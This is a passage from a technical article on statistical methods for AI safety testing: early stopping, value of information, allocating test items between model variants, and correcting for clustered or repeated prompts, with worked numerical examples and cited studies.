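| Bayes factor, normal prior | 1.1% | 94.1% | 405 | 0.05 |
| Bayes factor, prior fitted to the true mix of effects | 0.3% | 89.9% | 478 | 0.05 |

The group-sequential design missed the fewest improvements, but its false positive rate reached the full 5% allowed. The Bayes factor's threshold gets slowly stricter as data accumulate, so it detects clear improvements quickly but can miss marginal ones. The Bayes factor's smaller estimation error comes from shrinkage, which a developer could also apply after any of the other methods. Maharaj and colleagues similarly found that, on pass/fail data with a 10% conversion rate, the group-sequential design had the most power and the Bayes factor with uniform priors had the least.

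All of these methods need many items by the standards of a small safety test. Even the simulated improvement, equivalent to 4.4 points at a 95% pass rate, takes around 400 items per variant. A three-point gap, like the one between A and B, would take roughly twice as many.

Robotics researchers work with even fewer trials, often 10 to 60 per setting. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test for them that compares two success rates with a fixed error rate and a fixed maximum number of trials. They calculate in advance which combinations of successes should end the test, to keep the expected number of trials low. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a verdict. Their method needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also found that sequential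 testing needed far fewer trials than fixed batches on real pass/fail robot tasks, and that the reduction was larger when graders gave partial credit.

Stopping early saves more testing when the candidates are further apart. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used the recorded answers of 395 language models to identify the top three on the MMLU benchmark. This took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were clearly outside the top three and their testing could stop early. Finding the top three among only the 20 highest-scoring models took 31%. A developer choosing between two checkpoints of the same model is usually closer to the second case.

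### What to fix before the first item

A developer who cares mainly about expected loss can still use the simpler rule and check the results as often as it likes, provided it settles a few things before testing.

The first is a minimum sample. If A fails three of its first 56 items and B fails none, the expected loss of shipping B under uniform priors is already below 0.1 points. But a variant with a true pass rate of 95% passes all 56 items about 6% of the time, so B's clean run could easily be luck. Stopping early can also leave parts of the test unused. Deng and colleagues recommend running web experiments for whole weeks because weekday and weekend visitors may react differently. Similarly, a safety test should put the items in random order and run enough of them to cover every policy area.

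The developer also needs to set a maximum sample size and decide what to do if the test reaches it. Without a maximum, two equally safe variants could use 15,000 items each before the rule stopped the test. If neither variant's expected loss is within the tolerance at the maximum, the developer might keep the current model, or ship the variant with the lower expected loss if one has to ship. Schultzberg and Frånberg warn against setting the maximum too low for tests that stop on a Bayes factor, because the only tests that then reach the stopping threshold are those in which luck exaggerated the difference.

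The developer should also record the tolerance and the prior in advance, so that it can't change either one to meet a deadline when the expected loss is slightly above the tolerance. If it also wants to announce that the new model, B, is safer than the old one, it should choose a test that limits false positives for that claim before it sees any results, and be prepared to ship B without the announcement.

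## When is another item worth its cost, and which variant should get it?

A fixed tolerance of 0.1 points stays the same whether a graded answer costs ten cents or a thousand dollars, and whether the model serves a hundred people or a hundred million. A developer that can price both the answers and the lost points can decide more directly, by comparing the cost of further testing with the *value of information*. This is how much the new data are expected to reduce the expected loss of the final choice. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) credits Howard with the groundwork for this idea, and Raiffa and Schlaifer with applying it to choosing the best of several alternatives.

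### What certainty would be worth

Suppose someone offered to tell the developer the true pass rates of A and B. Without the offer, the developer ships B and gets a pass rate of $E[B]$ on average. With it, the developer ships whichever variant is better and gets $\max(A,B)$, which is the same as $B+\max(A-B,0)$. The offer is therefore worth

$$E[\max(A,B)]-E[B]=E[\max(A-B,0)].$$

The right-hand side is the expected loss of shipping B. If loss is measured in points of pass rate given up, the expected loss of shipping the better-looking variant is also the *value of perfect information*, which is the most that any real test could be worth. A developer who stops at a tolerance of 0.1 points does so because even certainty would be worth less than that.

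Suppose each point of pass rate given up costs $100,000 over the variant's time in service, and each answer costs $20 to run and grade. In the running example, certainty is worth 0.077 points, or $7,700, which would pay for 385 answers.

At these prices, a tolerance of 0.1 points can require far too much testing. If the variants are tied at 95%, it requires about 15,000 items per variant, at a cost of about $600,000. After the first 200 items, even certainty is worth only about $90,000.

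### The value of a finite batch

A real batch of items leaves some uncertainty, so it is worth less than certainty. To find the batch's value, the developer predicts its possible results, works out which variant to ship after each one, and averages the improvement.

The predictions come from the *beta-binomial distribution*, which describes a count when the success probability itself varies as a Beta. A variant with posterior Beta($a$, $b$) fails $f$ of its next $n$ items with probability

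$$\binom{n}{f}\frac{\mathrm{B}(a+n-f,\;b+f)}{\mathrm{B}(a,b)}.$$

In the running example, A has failed six more items than B. If each variant answers $n$ more items, the decision changes only if B fails at least seven more of the new ones than A does. With $F_A$ and $F_B$ for the new failures, the value of the batch is

$$\frac{E[\max(F_B-F_A-6,\,0)]}{202+n},$$

where 202 is the 200 items already answered plus the two imaginary ones from the uniform prior.

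| Further testing | Probability that A overtakes B | Value in points | Value in dollars | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 more items per variant | 0.07% | 0.00036 | $36 | $2,000 |
| 200 more items per variant | 1.9% | 0.0136 | $1,360 | $8,000 |
| Certainty | 7.8% | 0.077 | $7,700 | |

Neither batch is worth buying. No other size would be either, since the best value per answer, at about 350 items per variant, is only about $4, and an answer costs about five times that. A developer who could stop partway through a batch would save some of its cost, but probably not enough to make it worth buying. If a point were worth $10 million instead, the 200-item batch would be worth $136,000 and the developer should buy it, even though the expected loss is already below the tolerance.

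The value of a batch also depends on the decision it is for. The results that settle the comparison between A and B still leave a strong case for testing B further against the safety bar. With a 95% bar and a cost ratio of 20:1, the developer is still holding B back. B would clear the bar if it failed no more than six of 200 additional items, which has a probability of about 50%. Averaged over all possible results, this batch of 200 is worth about 35% of the cost of wrongly holding B back. The batch costs $4,000, so it is worth running if that delay would cost more than about $12,000.

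### Why looking one item ahead stops too early

Quadrupling the batch in the table makes it about 37 times as valuable, because B has six fewer failures than A and a small batch almost never overturns that lead. One more item per variant has zero value because it can narrow the lead by only one failure, which cannot change the decision. The smallest batch with any value is seven items per variant, which would change the decision only if B failed all seven and A passed them all.

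*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) warns that this S-shaped curve is almost guaranteed when an experiment gives only success or failure. A developer who compares the value of the next item with its cost will therefore stop as soon as one variant is a single pass ahead, however cheap the items are. The paper suggests calculating the value of $k$ observations at once, dividing it by $k$, and using the $k$ with the highest average. The developer can then run one item, update the posterior and repeat the calculation, without committing to all $k$ items.

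Economists have argued about how general this pattern is. Radner and Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that this depends on how information is measured, and that with a natural measure each extra unit is worth less than the one before. But a developer's cost depends on the number of test items, and when information is measured in items, its value curve for a variant with a clear lead is S-shaped.

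Quick formulas for the value of a batch can also be inaccurate. In the normal approximation, $n$ more items per variant move the gap between the posterior means by an amount with standard deviation $s\sqrt{n/(202+n)}$, where $s$ is the current standard deviation of the difference. Using this instead of $s$ in the normal formula for expected loss gives a value of 0.014 points for 200 more items per variant, close to the exact value. For 50 more items it gives 0.00025 points, about 30% too low, because it does not account for the small chance that B has a run of failures.

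### Working backwards from the last item

A developer who can stop after any item needs to know what to do after every possible sequence of results. According to a lecture co-written by Coleman, Abraham Wald invented sequential analysis to answer such questions after Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered one during their wartime work for the US government. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) described the best rule for choosing at each stage between acting now and taking another observation. It solved the problem explicitly for two actions and a constant cost per observation.

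The general method is *backward induction*. The developer starts with the last item it could run, works out the best action and its value after each possible result, and uses those values to decide about the item before it.

For example, suppose the current model has a known pass rate of 60%, and the posterior for its possible replacement's pass rate is Beta(4, 1), with a mean of 80%. The developer can test the replacement on at most two more items, and each costs the equivalent of 0.1 points.

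1. If the replacement fails the first item, its posterior becomes Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 66.7%, so it still leads. The probability that it also fails the second is one in three. Its mean would then fall to 57.1%, and keeping the current model would gain 2.86 points. The second item is therefore worth 0.95 points after a first failure, or 0.85 after paying for it.
2. If the replacement passes the first item, no result on the second can change the decision, so the developer stops.
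3. The probability of failing the first item is one in five. Buying that item therefore brings an average gain of 0.17 points from being able to continue, for a cost of 0.1 points, and the developer should buy it.

If the developer had looked only one item ahead, they would have stopped at once, because the first item can't change the decision by itself. They would also have rejected a fixed batch of two items, which costs 0.2 points but is worth only 0.19. Testing is worth its cost here only because the developer can stop after a pass.

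A full tree of experiments soon becomes too large to calculate. With 100 possible experiments, ten outcomes for each and five steps to plan, *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* counts $10^{15}$ paths. Two variants with pass/fail results are much easier, because only the four counts of passes and failures matter, not their order. A few hundred items per variant still give hundreds of millions of combinations, so for most developers the best average value over $k$ items is probably good enough.

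### A stopping rule without a prior

The value of a batch depends on the prior. In *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling*, Adusumilli avoids choosing a prior by minimizing worst-case regret, which here includes both the pass rate given up and the cost of testing. The evaluator must still decide how much each answer costs relative to a point of pass rate.

Adusumilli's solution is remarkably simple. The developer divides the answers between the variants in proportion to the standard deviations of their results, which is called *Neyman allocation*. For pass/fail tests of two nearly equal variants, this means equal numbers. The developer stops when the gap between the observed pass rates, multiplied by the number of observations, reaches a fixed threshold, and then ships the leader. With equal numbers of items, that is a threshold for the lead in passes:

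$$|\text{passes}_A-\text{passes}_B|\;\ge\;0.536\,\sigma^{4/3}c^{-1/3},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single result and $c$ is the cost of an answer divided by the cost of giving up the whole pass rate, 100 points.

At a pass rate of 95%, $\sigma$ is about 0.218. An answer costs $20 and 100 points cost $10 million, so $c$ is 0.000002 and the threshold is 5.6. The developer should therefore stop when one variant is six passes ahead, which is B's lead in the running example. Because of the cube root, the threshold changes proportionally less than prices do. If a point were worth $10 million instead of $100,000, the developer would need a lead of 26 passes.

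In the least favourable case, this rule picks the worse variant about 23% of the time. At the prices used here, the two variants in that case differ by about one point, and the test takes around 590 answers in total. Collecting enough answers to make a wrong choice much less likely would cost more than it saved. A developer who fixed the number of answers in advance would need about two-thirds more to do equally well.

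Adusumilli contrasts this with the best rule under a normal prior. If two variants are still tied after many items, a developer with a normal prior concludes that they are probably almost equally good and will stop at a smaller lead. Under the minimax rule, the developer plans for the least favourable case, in which the variants differ by a definite amount, so they treat the tie as noise and require the same lead as before. Even so, two equally safe variants would need only about 650 answers on average, compared with around 30,000 under the 0.1-point tolerance.

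The theory assumes that results are approximately normal and that the cost of each answer is small relative to the stakes of the decision. Simulations of websites where about 40% of visitors leave gave results close to its predictions. At a pass rate of 95%, a lead of six can come from just six or seven failures, so the approximation is less reliable and it is still sensible to set a minimum sample size.

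### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Many evaluators want to know how good a model is without having a particular choice in mind. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a package from the UK AI Security Institute that computes a Bayesian interval for the model's performance after each batch and stops testing once the interval is narrower than a chosen width. With the default 97% interval and a width of five points, testing stops when the interval extends about 2.5 points on either side of the estimate. If reaching the chosen width would take impractically many observations, optstop can stop once the interval is barely narrowing.

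Optstop applies this rule at two levels. It can stop repeating a single prompt once the model's behaviour on it is clear, and it can stop a whole task once it has tried enough prompts. Pilditch tested it in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass/fail, ordered grades and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. Each test ran in full, with about 200 items and ten repetitions per item, while the software recorded where it would have stopped.

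Early stopping would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The average score changed by 0.6 points and no score changed by more than 2.2. Pilditch acknowledges that these savings depend on the large number of trials originally planned. A developer who runs each of 200 items once has far fewer trials to cut. Savings averaged 73% with pass/fail scores and 95% with continuous ones, because each continuous score carries more information. Pilditch therefore recommends graded scores over pass/fail ones where the task allows them.

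Stopping a test once the interval is narrow can be dangerous when an event is rare, because the event may not have occurred yet. When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings triggered this adjustment, since the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately. The adjustment suits a search for rare dangerous capabilities, where scores are near zero. On a safety test, the rare events are failures and scores are near 100%, so a developer would need to have optstop estimate the failure rate instead of the pass rate for the same protection.

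In the running example, a developer aiming for a five-point interval would keep testing after the comparison was settled. With the simple Beta posteriors and a 97% interval, it would need about 220 items for B and 425 for A. It would spend nearly all of the extra $5,000 measuring the variant it doesn't intend to ship.

A decision can need even less precision when a variant is clearly bad. If a variant passes 18 of its first 30 items, the 95% interval for its pass rate runs from about 42% to 75%. That interval is wide, but all of it is well below a 95% bar, so the variant can be rejected without more testing. A five-point interval can also be far too wide, for instance when two variants are half a point apart or when one is close to the bar.

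A more precise estimate of the pass rate is worth paying for when the developer has other uses for it, such as publishing it, comparing it with next year's model, or building a prior from it. The $7,700 limit covers only the choice between A and B, so it leaves out the value of these uses.

### Items that cost different amounts

So far every answer has cost $20, but according to Pilditch, a single task on some agentic benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. The developer then has to decide which kind of item to buy.

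The greedy method in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection* (2010) buys the item with the highest net value of information, which is its value minus its cost. With a fixed budget, this can favour expensive items too much. Suppose an agent task costs $200 and is worth $260, while a short prompt costs $20 and is worth $40. The agent task has the higher net value, $60 against $20, but the same $200 would buy ten prompts worth up to $400. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) instead orders items by their usefulness per unit of cost, which is close to optimal when each item costs much less than the total budget.

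But a developer also needs to run some of the expensive items. The pass rate is meant to cover everything users will ask for, and a variant that refuses harmful questions in conversation may still carry out a harmful task as an agent. If agent tasks make up half of real use, they must count for half of the estimated pass rate, even if the test includes only a few of them.

With the weights fixed in this way, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from choosing the number of items of each kind in proportion to

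$$\frac{W\sigma}{\sqrt{c}},$$

where $W$ is that kind's share of real use, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its results and $c$ is now its cost per item. Suppose the two kinds have equal shares and equal standard deviations, but an agent task costs $180 and a prompt costs $20. The developer should then run one agent task for every three prompts. A budget of $12,000 per variant buys 50 agent tasks and 150 prompts, and the variance of the estimate is 20% lower than with 60 of each. If the variants fail more often on agent tasks, as seems likely, the standard deviation for those tasks is higher and they deserve a larger share.

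Mixing items also makes comparisons unfair if one variant gets more of the easy ones. Zouhar and colleagues handle this by estimating each model's quality and each item's difficulty, then predicting the missing results. Giving both variants the same items avoids the problem.

### Which prompts to repeat or check

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a developer can also use its test budget to repeat prompts. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep a separate Beta posterior for every prompt to count the prompts on which a system behaves as desired with at least a given probability, such as 95%. After each answer, their greedy method picks the prompt whose next answer is expected to most reduce the uncertainty in that count.

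On two agentic benchmarks, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than cycling through all the prompts. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it saved no answers at the 95% threshold, because the model refused nearly all the requests and confirming that a refusal rate is above 95% takes many repetitions of almost every prompt. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it took few repetitions to settle the prompts the model usually refused, and the method needed 54% to 84% fewer answers.

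To compare two systems, Kher and colleagues choose the prompt that is most informative about both together and run both systems on it. In a simulation with half as many answers per system as there were prompts, this method identified the better system in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for cycling through the prompts. These results apply to a fixed set of prompts, and a developer would learn little about how a variant will behave on new requests by running the same prompt a twentieth time.

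A developer faces a similar choice when a model grades every answer and people can check only some of them. The usual advice, Neyman allocation applied to prompts, is to check the answers whose grades are least certain. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) shows that this can backfire if the developer wants to stop checking as soon as it knows whether an update is better, worse or about the same.

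Suppose the grader is 99% sure that only the new version answered a prompt correctly. Under Neyman allocation, people rarely check that prompt, so each check has to count for many that didn't happen. If a check showed that only the old version was correct, the estimate would change sharply. To keep its error guarantee, the sequential test has to allow for that change in advance, so it can move only slightly towards a conclusion after each check, even if the grader never makes such a mistake. In simulations from the paper that introduced SOLD, Neyman allocation needed *more* human checks as the grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. SOLD checks each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the true result could fall below the prediction, and it needed fewer checks than any of the alternatives tested.

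### Should the leader or the challenger get the next item?

With two variants, Adusumilli's rule divides the answers equally. But after some results are known, equal division isn't always the best way to allocate a given number of further answers. The table gives the exact value, in points, of three ways to allocate the same number of answers in the running example.

| Further answers | Split equally | All on A | All on B |
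|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00036 | 0 | 0.00056 |
| 400 | 0.0136 | 0.0009 | 0.0058 |

Testing A on 100 more items has no value, because even if A passed them all, its posterior mean would rise only to 95.7%, still below B's 96.5%. A would need 174 passes in a row to overtake B, but B would fall behind after seven failures in a row. A short test should therefore go to B, the current leader, to check for a serious weakness. With many more items to allocate, A has a real chance of catching up, and it is best to split the items equally.

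The normal approximation reverses the ranking in the first row. It gives 100 more answers from A a value of 0.0004 points, more than it gives an equal split, and 100 more from B a value of almost nothing. When pass rates are near 100%, a developer should use the exact beta-binomial predictions to allocate a small batch.

*Thompson sampling* is a popular alternative. Before each item, the developer draws one pass rate at random from each variant's posterior and tests the variant with the higher draw. In the running example, A would get the next item with probability 7.8%, which is its probability of being the better variant. This method suits a website, where every visitor who sees the worse page may be a lost sale. In a safety test before release, a failed item harms nobody and the developer cares only about the final choice, so Thompson sampling tends to test the leader too often. *Optimal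 Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* also calls it a poor fit for expensive experiments, because it chooses each one partly at random.

### Many variants

With many variants, the developer can avoid much more testing, because it can soon stop testing the bad ones. Computer scientists call this problem *best-arm identification*, after the arms of a row of slot machines. The goal is to find the best arm with a limited number of pulls, regardless of what those pulls pay out.

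Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, tested two methods for choosing which candidate to test next, on sets of 103 to 205 models or prompts. The simpler method, UCB-E, adds a bonus to each candidate's average score and tests the candidate with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a candidate answers more items. Bad candidates soon stop being tested because their averages are too low for the bonus to make up the difference. The second method also predicts missing results from patterns in earlier ones. The two methods could find the best candidate with 5% to 15% of the usual resources.

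As in the search for the top three models on MMLU, the saving depends heavily on the gaps between the top candidates' scores. The number of items needed to separate a candidate from the best one is roughly proportional to $1/\text{gap}^2$, so Zhou and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by summing $1/\text{gap}^2$ over all the other candidates. For 154 models on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the sum is 966, but it rises to 4,462 without GPT-4 Turbo, the clear winner.

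By the same measure, choosing between two checkpoints three percentage points apart has a difficulty of about 1,100, which makes it harder than finding the best of those 154 models. If the checkpoints are one point apart, the difficulty is 10,000. The measure overstates the difficulty when pass rates are near 100%, because results vary less there, but it explains why a developer with two similar fine-tunes shouldn't expect savings of 85% to 95%.

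Better predictions help somewhat. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) predicts missing scores from the pattern of results across models and items, while keeping each model's estimated accuracy unbiased. In tests covering 2,200 models, this method needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to identify the best model 95% of the time. A developer with four fine-tunes and a new safety test has no such pattern of results to learn from.

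Zouhar and colleagues suggest a rule that needs no predictions. After a warm-up in which every model answers some items, they choose the next model to test with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With five variants, the leader gets 44% of the new answers and the last gets 9%. They prove that this allocation is best if all models' scores are equally variable and mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most. But the leader keeps getting the largest share even when it is far ahead, so they also propose a method that favours comparisons whose outcome is still in doubt.

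If the budget is very small, the developer should leave some variants out from the start. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* shows that when many alternatives look identical, ignoring some completely is often better than dividing the measurements equally. The S-shaped curve explains this, since the developer learns almost nothing from a few items per variant.

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, money for 200 answers, and a prior under which pass rates average 95% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If each checkpoint gets ten items, several will almost certainly pass all ten, and picking one of those raises the expected pass rate by only about 0.10 points over picking any of the 20 at random. If the developer instead drops 16 checkpoints at random and tests the other four on 50 items each, the expected gain is about 0.29 points. Either way, the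 winner's raw score will overstate its true pass rate, an effect known as the winner's curse.

Testing in stages also takes time. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on efficient evaluation in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and found that sequential methods can lengthen the evaluation, because each round has to wait for the results of the last. Methods with a fixed budget move effort between models without reducing the total. A developer can limit the delay by testing in a few large batches. After each batch, it can stop testing any variant if knowing its exact pass rate would be worth less than the cost of the next batch.

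## What changes when test items are correlated?

A large batch is worth running only if its items provide new information. A developer who writes 20 scenarios and words each one in ten ways has 200 items, but a variant that fails one wording of a scenario will probably fail some of the others. The calculations so far assume that all answers are independent, so they understate the uncertainty for a test like this.

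Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem, usually more severely. But dependence between the two variants' results can help. When both answer the same items, they tend to fail the same hard ones, which makes the difference between them easier to measure.

### The design effect

A *cluster* is a group of items that tend to pass or fail together. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the correlation between the results of two items from the same cluster. It is 0 if the items are independent and 1 if every cluster passes or fails as a whole. If a variant fails 6% of items and the ICC is 0.2, its chance of failing an item rises to about 25% once it has failed another item in the same cluster.

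Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result. The number of passes in a cluster of $m$ items then has variance

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}\,\sigma^2,$$

because each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of items adds a covariance of $\mathrm{ICC}\,\sigma^2$. For independent items, the variance would be just $m\sigma^2$. The ratio of the two is the *design effect*:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}.$$

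Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

In the running example, suppose the 200 items are 20 clusters of ten and the ICC is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the test gives about as much information as 71 independent items. As a quick approximation, the developer can divide all the counts by 2.8 before updating the prior. A then has 67.1 passes and 4.3 failures, while B has 69.3 passes and 2.1 failures.

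| | Independent items | 20 clusters of ten, ICC 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that B beats A | 92.2% | about 78% |
| Expected loss of shipping B | 0.077 points | about 0.47 points |
| Probability that B meets a 95% safety bar | 87.9% | about 68% |

B's lead is still about three points, but its expected loss is now almost five times the tolerance, so testing continues. Much weaker clustering would also change the decision, because with clusters of ten, an ICC of 0.02 is enough to push B's expected loss above 0.1 points.

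### How strongly do real items cluster?

An ICC of 0.2 is plausible for rewordings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured clustering with *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. If $s_{i,c}$ is the result on item $i$ of cluster $c$, $\bar s$ is the average result and $n$ is the number of items, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s),$$

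where SE is the ordinary standard error. When two items in a cluster are both above the average or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows.

On MGSM, a set of 250 maths questions that each appear in ten languages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and an ICC of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 on another reading test, RACE-H. A safety test that translates the same harmful request into several languages has the same structure as MGSM.

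*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) worded each of 24 scenarios about biomedical misuse in 20 ways and counted how often five models disclosed technical details. Its confidence intervals come from resampling whole scenarios. Comparing their widths with those for 480 independent prompts gives a design effect of about 1.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 6.9 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 480 prompts were therefore equivalent to about 300 independent ones for DeepSeek but only about 60 for Gemini.

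Clustering therefore depends on the model as well as the items, so a developer can't safely reuse a design effect from an earlier variant. Clustering can also change the result of a comparison. Gemini and DeepSeek had disclosure rates of 36.7% and 49.2%, and that gap would be almost four standard errors if the prompts were independent. But the scenario-level test by Zhu and colleagues, which also adjusted for comparing ten pairs of models, gave a p-value of 0.056.

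### Why more wordings can't replace more scenarios

With an ICC of 0.2, the number of scenarios matters much more than the number of wordings.

| Scenarios | Wordings of each | Total items | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 167 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 96 |

The effective sample size can't exceed the number of scenarios divided by the ICC, however many wordings the developer adds. With 20 scenarios and an ICC of 0.2, the limit is 100. Extra wordings give a more precise estimate of how a variant handles those 20 scenarios, but no information about how it would handle a new one.

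Rewording is still worthwhile if new scenarios are expensive. Suppose a scenario costs $S$ to write, and each wording costs $c$ to run and grade on both variants. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate comes from using

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{S}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{ICC}}{\mathrm{ICC}}}$$

wordings per scenario. If a scenario costs $160 and each wording costs $40, that is four wordings.

Repeated answers to one prompt are a cluster too. Miller splits the variance of the average score into a part that repeats can reduce and a part that they can't. With $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each,

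$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is a prompt's own pass rate and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of single answers to prompt $i$. If pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a second answer to each prompt reduces the variance by a third and four answers reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

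Repeating prompts can help even less in safety tests, because most prompts never fail. Suppose 5% of prompts fail half the time and the rest always pass. The ICC between answers to the same prompt is then about 0.49, so 200 prompts with unlimited repeats give about as much information as 410 prompts with one answer each.

Lowering the model's *sampling temperature*, which makes its answers less random, doesn't avoid this limit. In one of Miller's examples, a true/false test, setting the temperature to zero means each prompt either always passes or always fails. This triples the variance that repeats can't reduce, from 1/12 to 1/4. The developer would also be testing the model at a setting that its users may not have.

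*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated runs are independent. Ten models searched for 95 known software vulnerabilities, four times under each of two conditions. The analysis gave each model a strength and each vulnerability a difficulty, then modelled the number of successes in four runs with either a binomial or a beta-binomial distribution. The beta-binomial, which allows runs to be correlated, predicted held-out results better by 155 units of log score, with a standard error of about 21. With a more flexible model of difficulty, the advantage was still about 105 units.

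A run can't influence the next one, so the correlation probably arises because particular vulnerabilities are easier or harder for some models than the general difficulty score suggests. One sentence in the paper mistakenly says that a low concentration parameter makes runs agree less than independent runs would, when it makes them agree more. The company behind the benchmark sells vulnerability scanners, but it has no obvious commercial interest in which distribution fits better.

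### A hierarchical model for clustered items

Clustered standard errors are easy to calculate, but like ordinary ones they are zero when a variant passes every item. They are also unreliable when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues use a hierarchical Bayesian model instead:

$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,1),\qquad d\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(1,1),\qquad \theta_t\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\big).$$

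Here $\theta$ is the variant's overall pass rate and $\theta_t$ is its pass rate on cluster $t$. The concentration $d$ controls how much clusters differ, and the ICC is $1/(1+d)$, so an ICC of 0.2 corresponds to $d=4$. Averaging over the unknown $\theta_t$ gives the number of passes in each cluster a beta-binomial distribution. The developer therefore needs only one count per cluster to fit the model, by *importance sampling*:

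1. Draw many pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their priors.
2. Weight each pair by the probability of the observed counts under that pair, which is a product of one beta-binomial probability per cluster.
3. Draw again from these pairs, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. The resulting values of $\theta$ are a sample from its posterior.

Bowyer and colleagues compute intervals from a posterior sample. A developer can draw such a sample for each variant and average $\max(A-B,0)$ over pairs of draws, where $A$ and $B$ are the variants' pass rates, to get the expected loss from choosing variant B. When the pass rate is around 95%, most draws from a uniform prior contribute little to the estimate, so this method needs many more draws than simulating from a known Beta posterior.

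The model's estimate of clustering depends on how the failures are spread across scenarios. At a pass rate of 97%, if B's six failures come from six different scenarios, the counts favour independence over an ICC of 0.2 by about 80 to 1. If all six come from one scenario, the counts favour an ICC of 0.2 over independence by more than 300,000 to 1. The developer should check how the failures are spread before using any formula, since six failures in one scenario may have a single cause that more training can fix.

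The Gamma(1, 1) prior for $d$ implies a median ICC of 0.59 and only about a 2% probability that the ICC is 0.2 or less. A developer who expects milder clustering should choose a prior that puts more weight on larger values of $d$.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both ordinary and clustered standard errors gave intervals that missed the true rate too often on small tests. Only the hierarchical model had the right coverage at every test size. But, as in their simpler simulation, they generated the data from the same model and priors that the hierarchical method uses.

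### Prompts that never fail

A Beta distribution can also fit the differences between prompts poorly, because a model may fail often on a few kinds of prompts and be almost perfectly reliable on the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed no technical details on any of the 80 prompts in three of BioDisclose's six domains, but disclosed some on 24 of 80 in a fourth.

In the earlier example, 5% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. A Beta distribution with the same average and ICC fits this poorly, because it puts about 8% of prompts at failure rates between 1% and 25%, where there are none. It has only two parameters, so it can't match both the share of reliable prompts and how often the others fail.

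One remedy is a mixture model in which some prompts never fail and the failure rates of the others follow a Beta distribution. But the data can't fully separate the two groups, because a prompt with a 5% failure rate has a 60% chance of passing ten times in a row. The misfit probably matters less for estimating the average pass rate, which depends mainly on the mean and the ICC, than for deciding which prompts to repeat.

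Software can also make a model fit the data poorly. The model in the optstop package caps every prompt's pass rate at 99.75% to keep the calculation stable, so it can't estimate a variant's failure rate as lower than 1 in 400, even if the variant has never failed.

### When both variants answer the same items

A *paired comparison* uses the fact that both variants answered the same items. Suppose again that the 200 items are independent of each other and that the matched results are as follows.

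| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 187 | 1 |
| **A fails** | 7 | 5 |

The totals are unchanged. Let $u$ be the probability that only A fails an item, $v$ the probability that only B fails it, and $w$ the probability that both do. The difference in pass rates is

$$B-A=(1-v-w)-(1-u-w)=u-v.$$

The probability of a shared failure cancels out, so whether B is better depends only on the eight items where the variants disagreed. B passed seven of them.

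A Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) prior adds one imaginary item to each cell of the table, which makes the counts 188, 2, 8 and 6. Let $r=u/(u+v)$ be the share of disagreements in which A fails. A standard property of the Dirichlet distribution gives $r$ a Beta(8, 2) posterior that is independent of the total rate of disagreement, $u+v$. The posterior mean of $u+v$ is 10/204.

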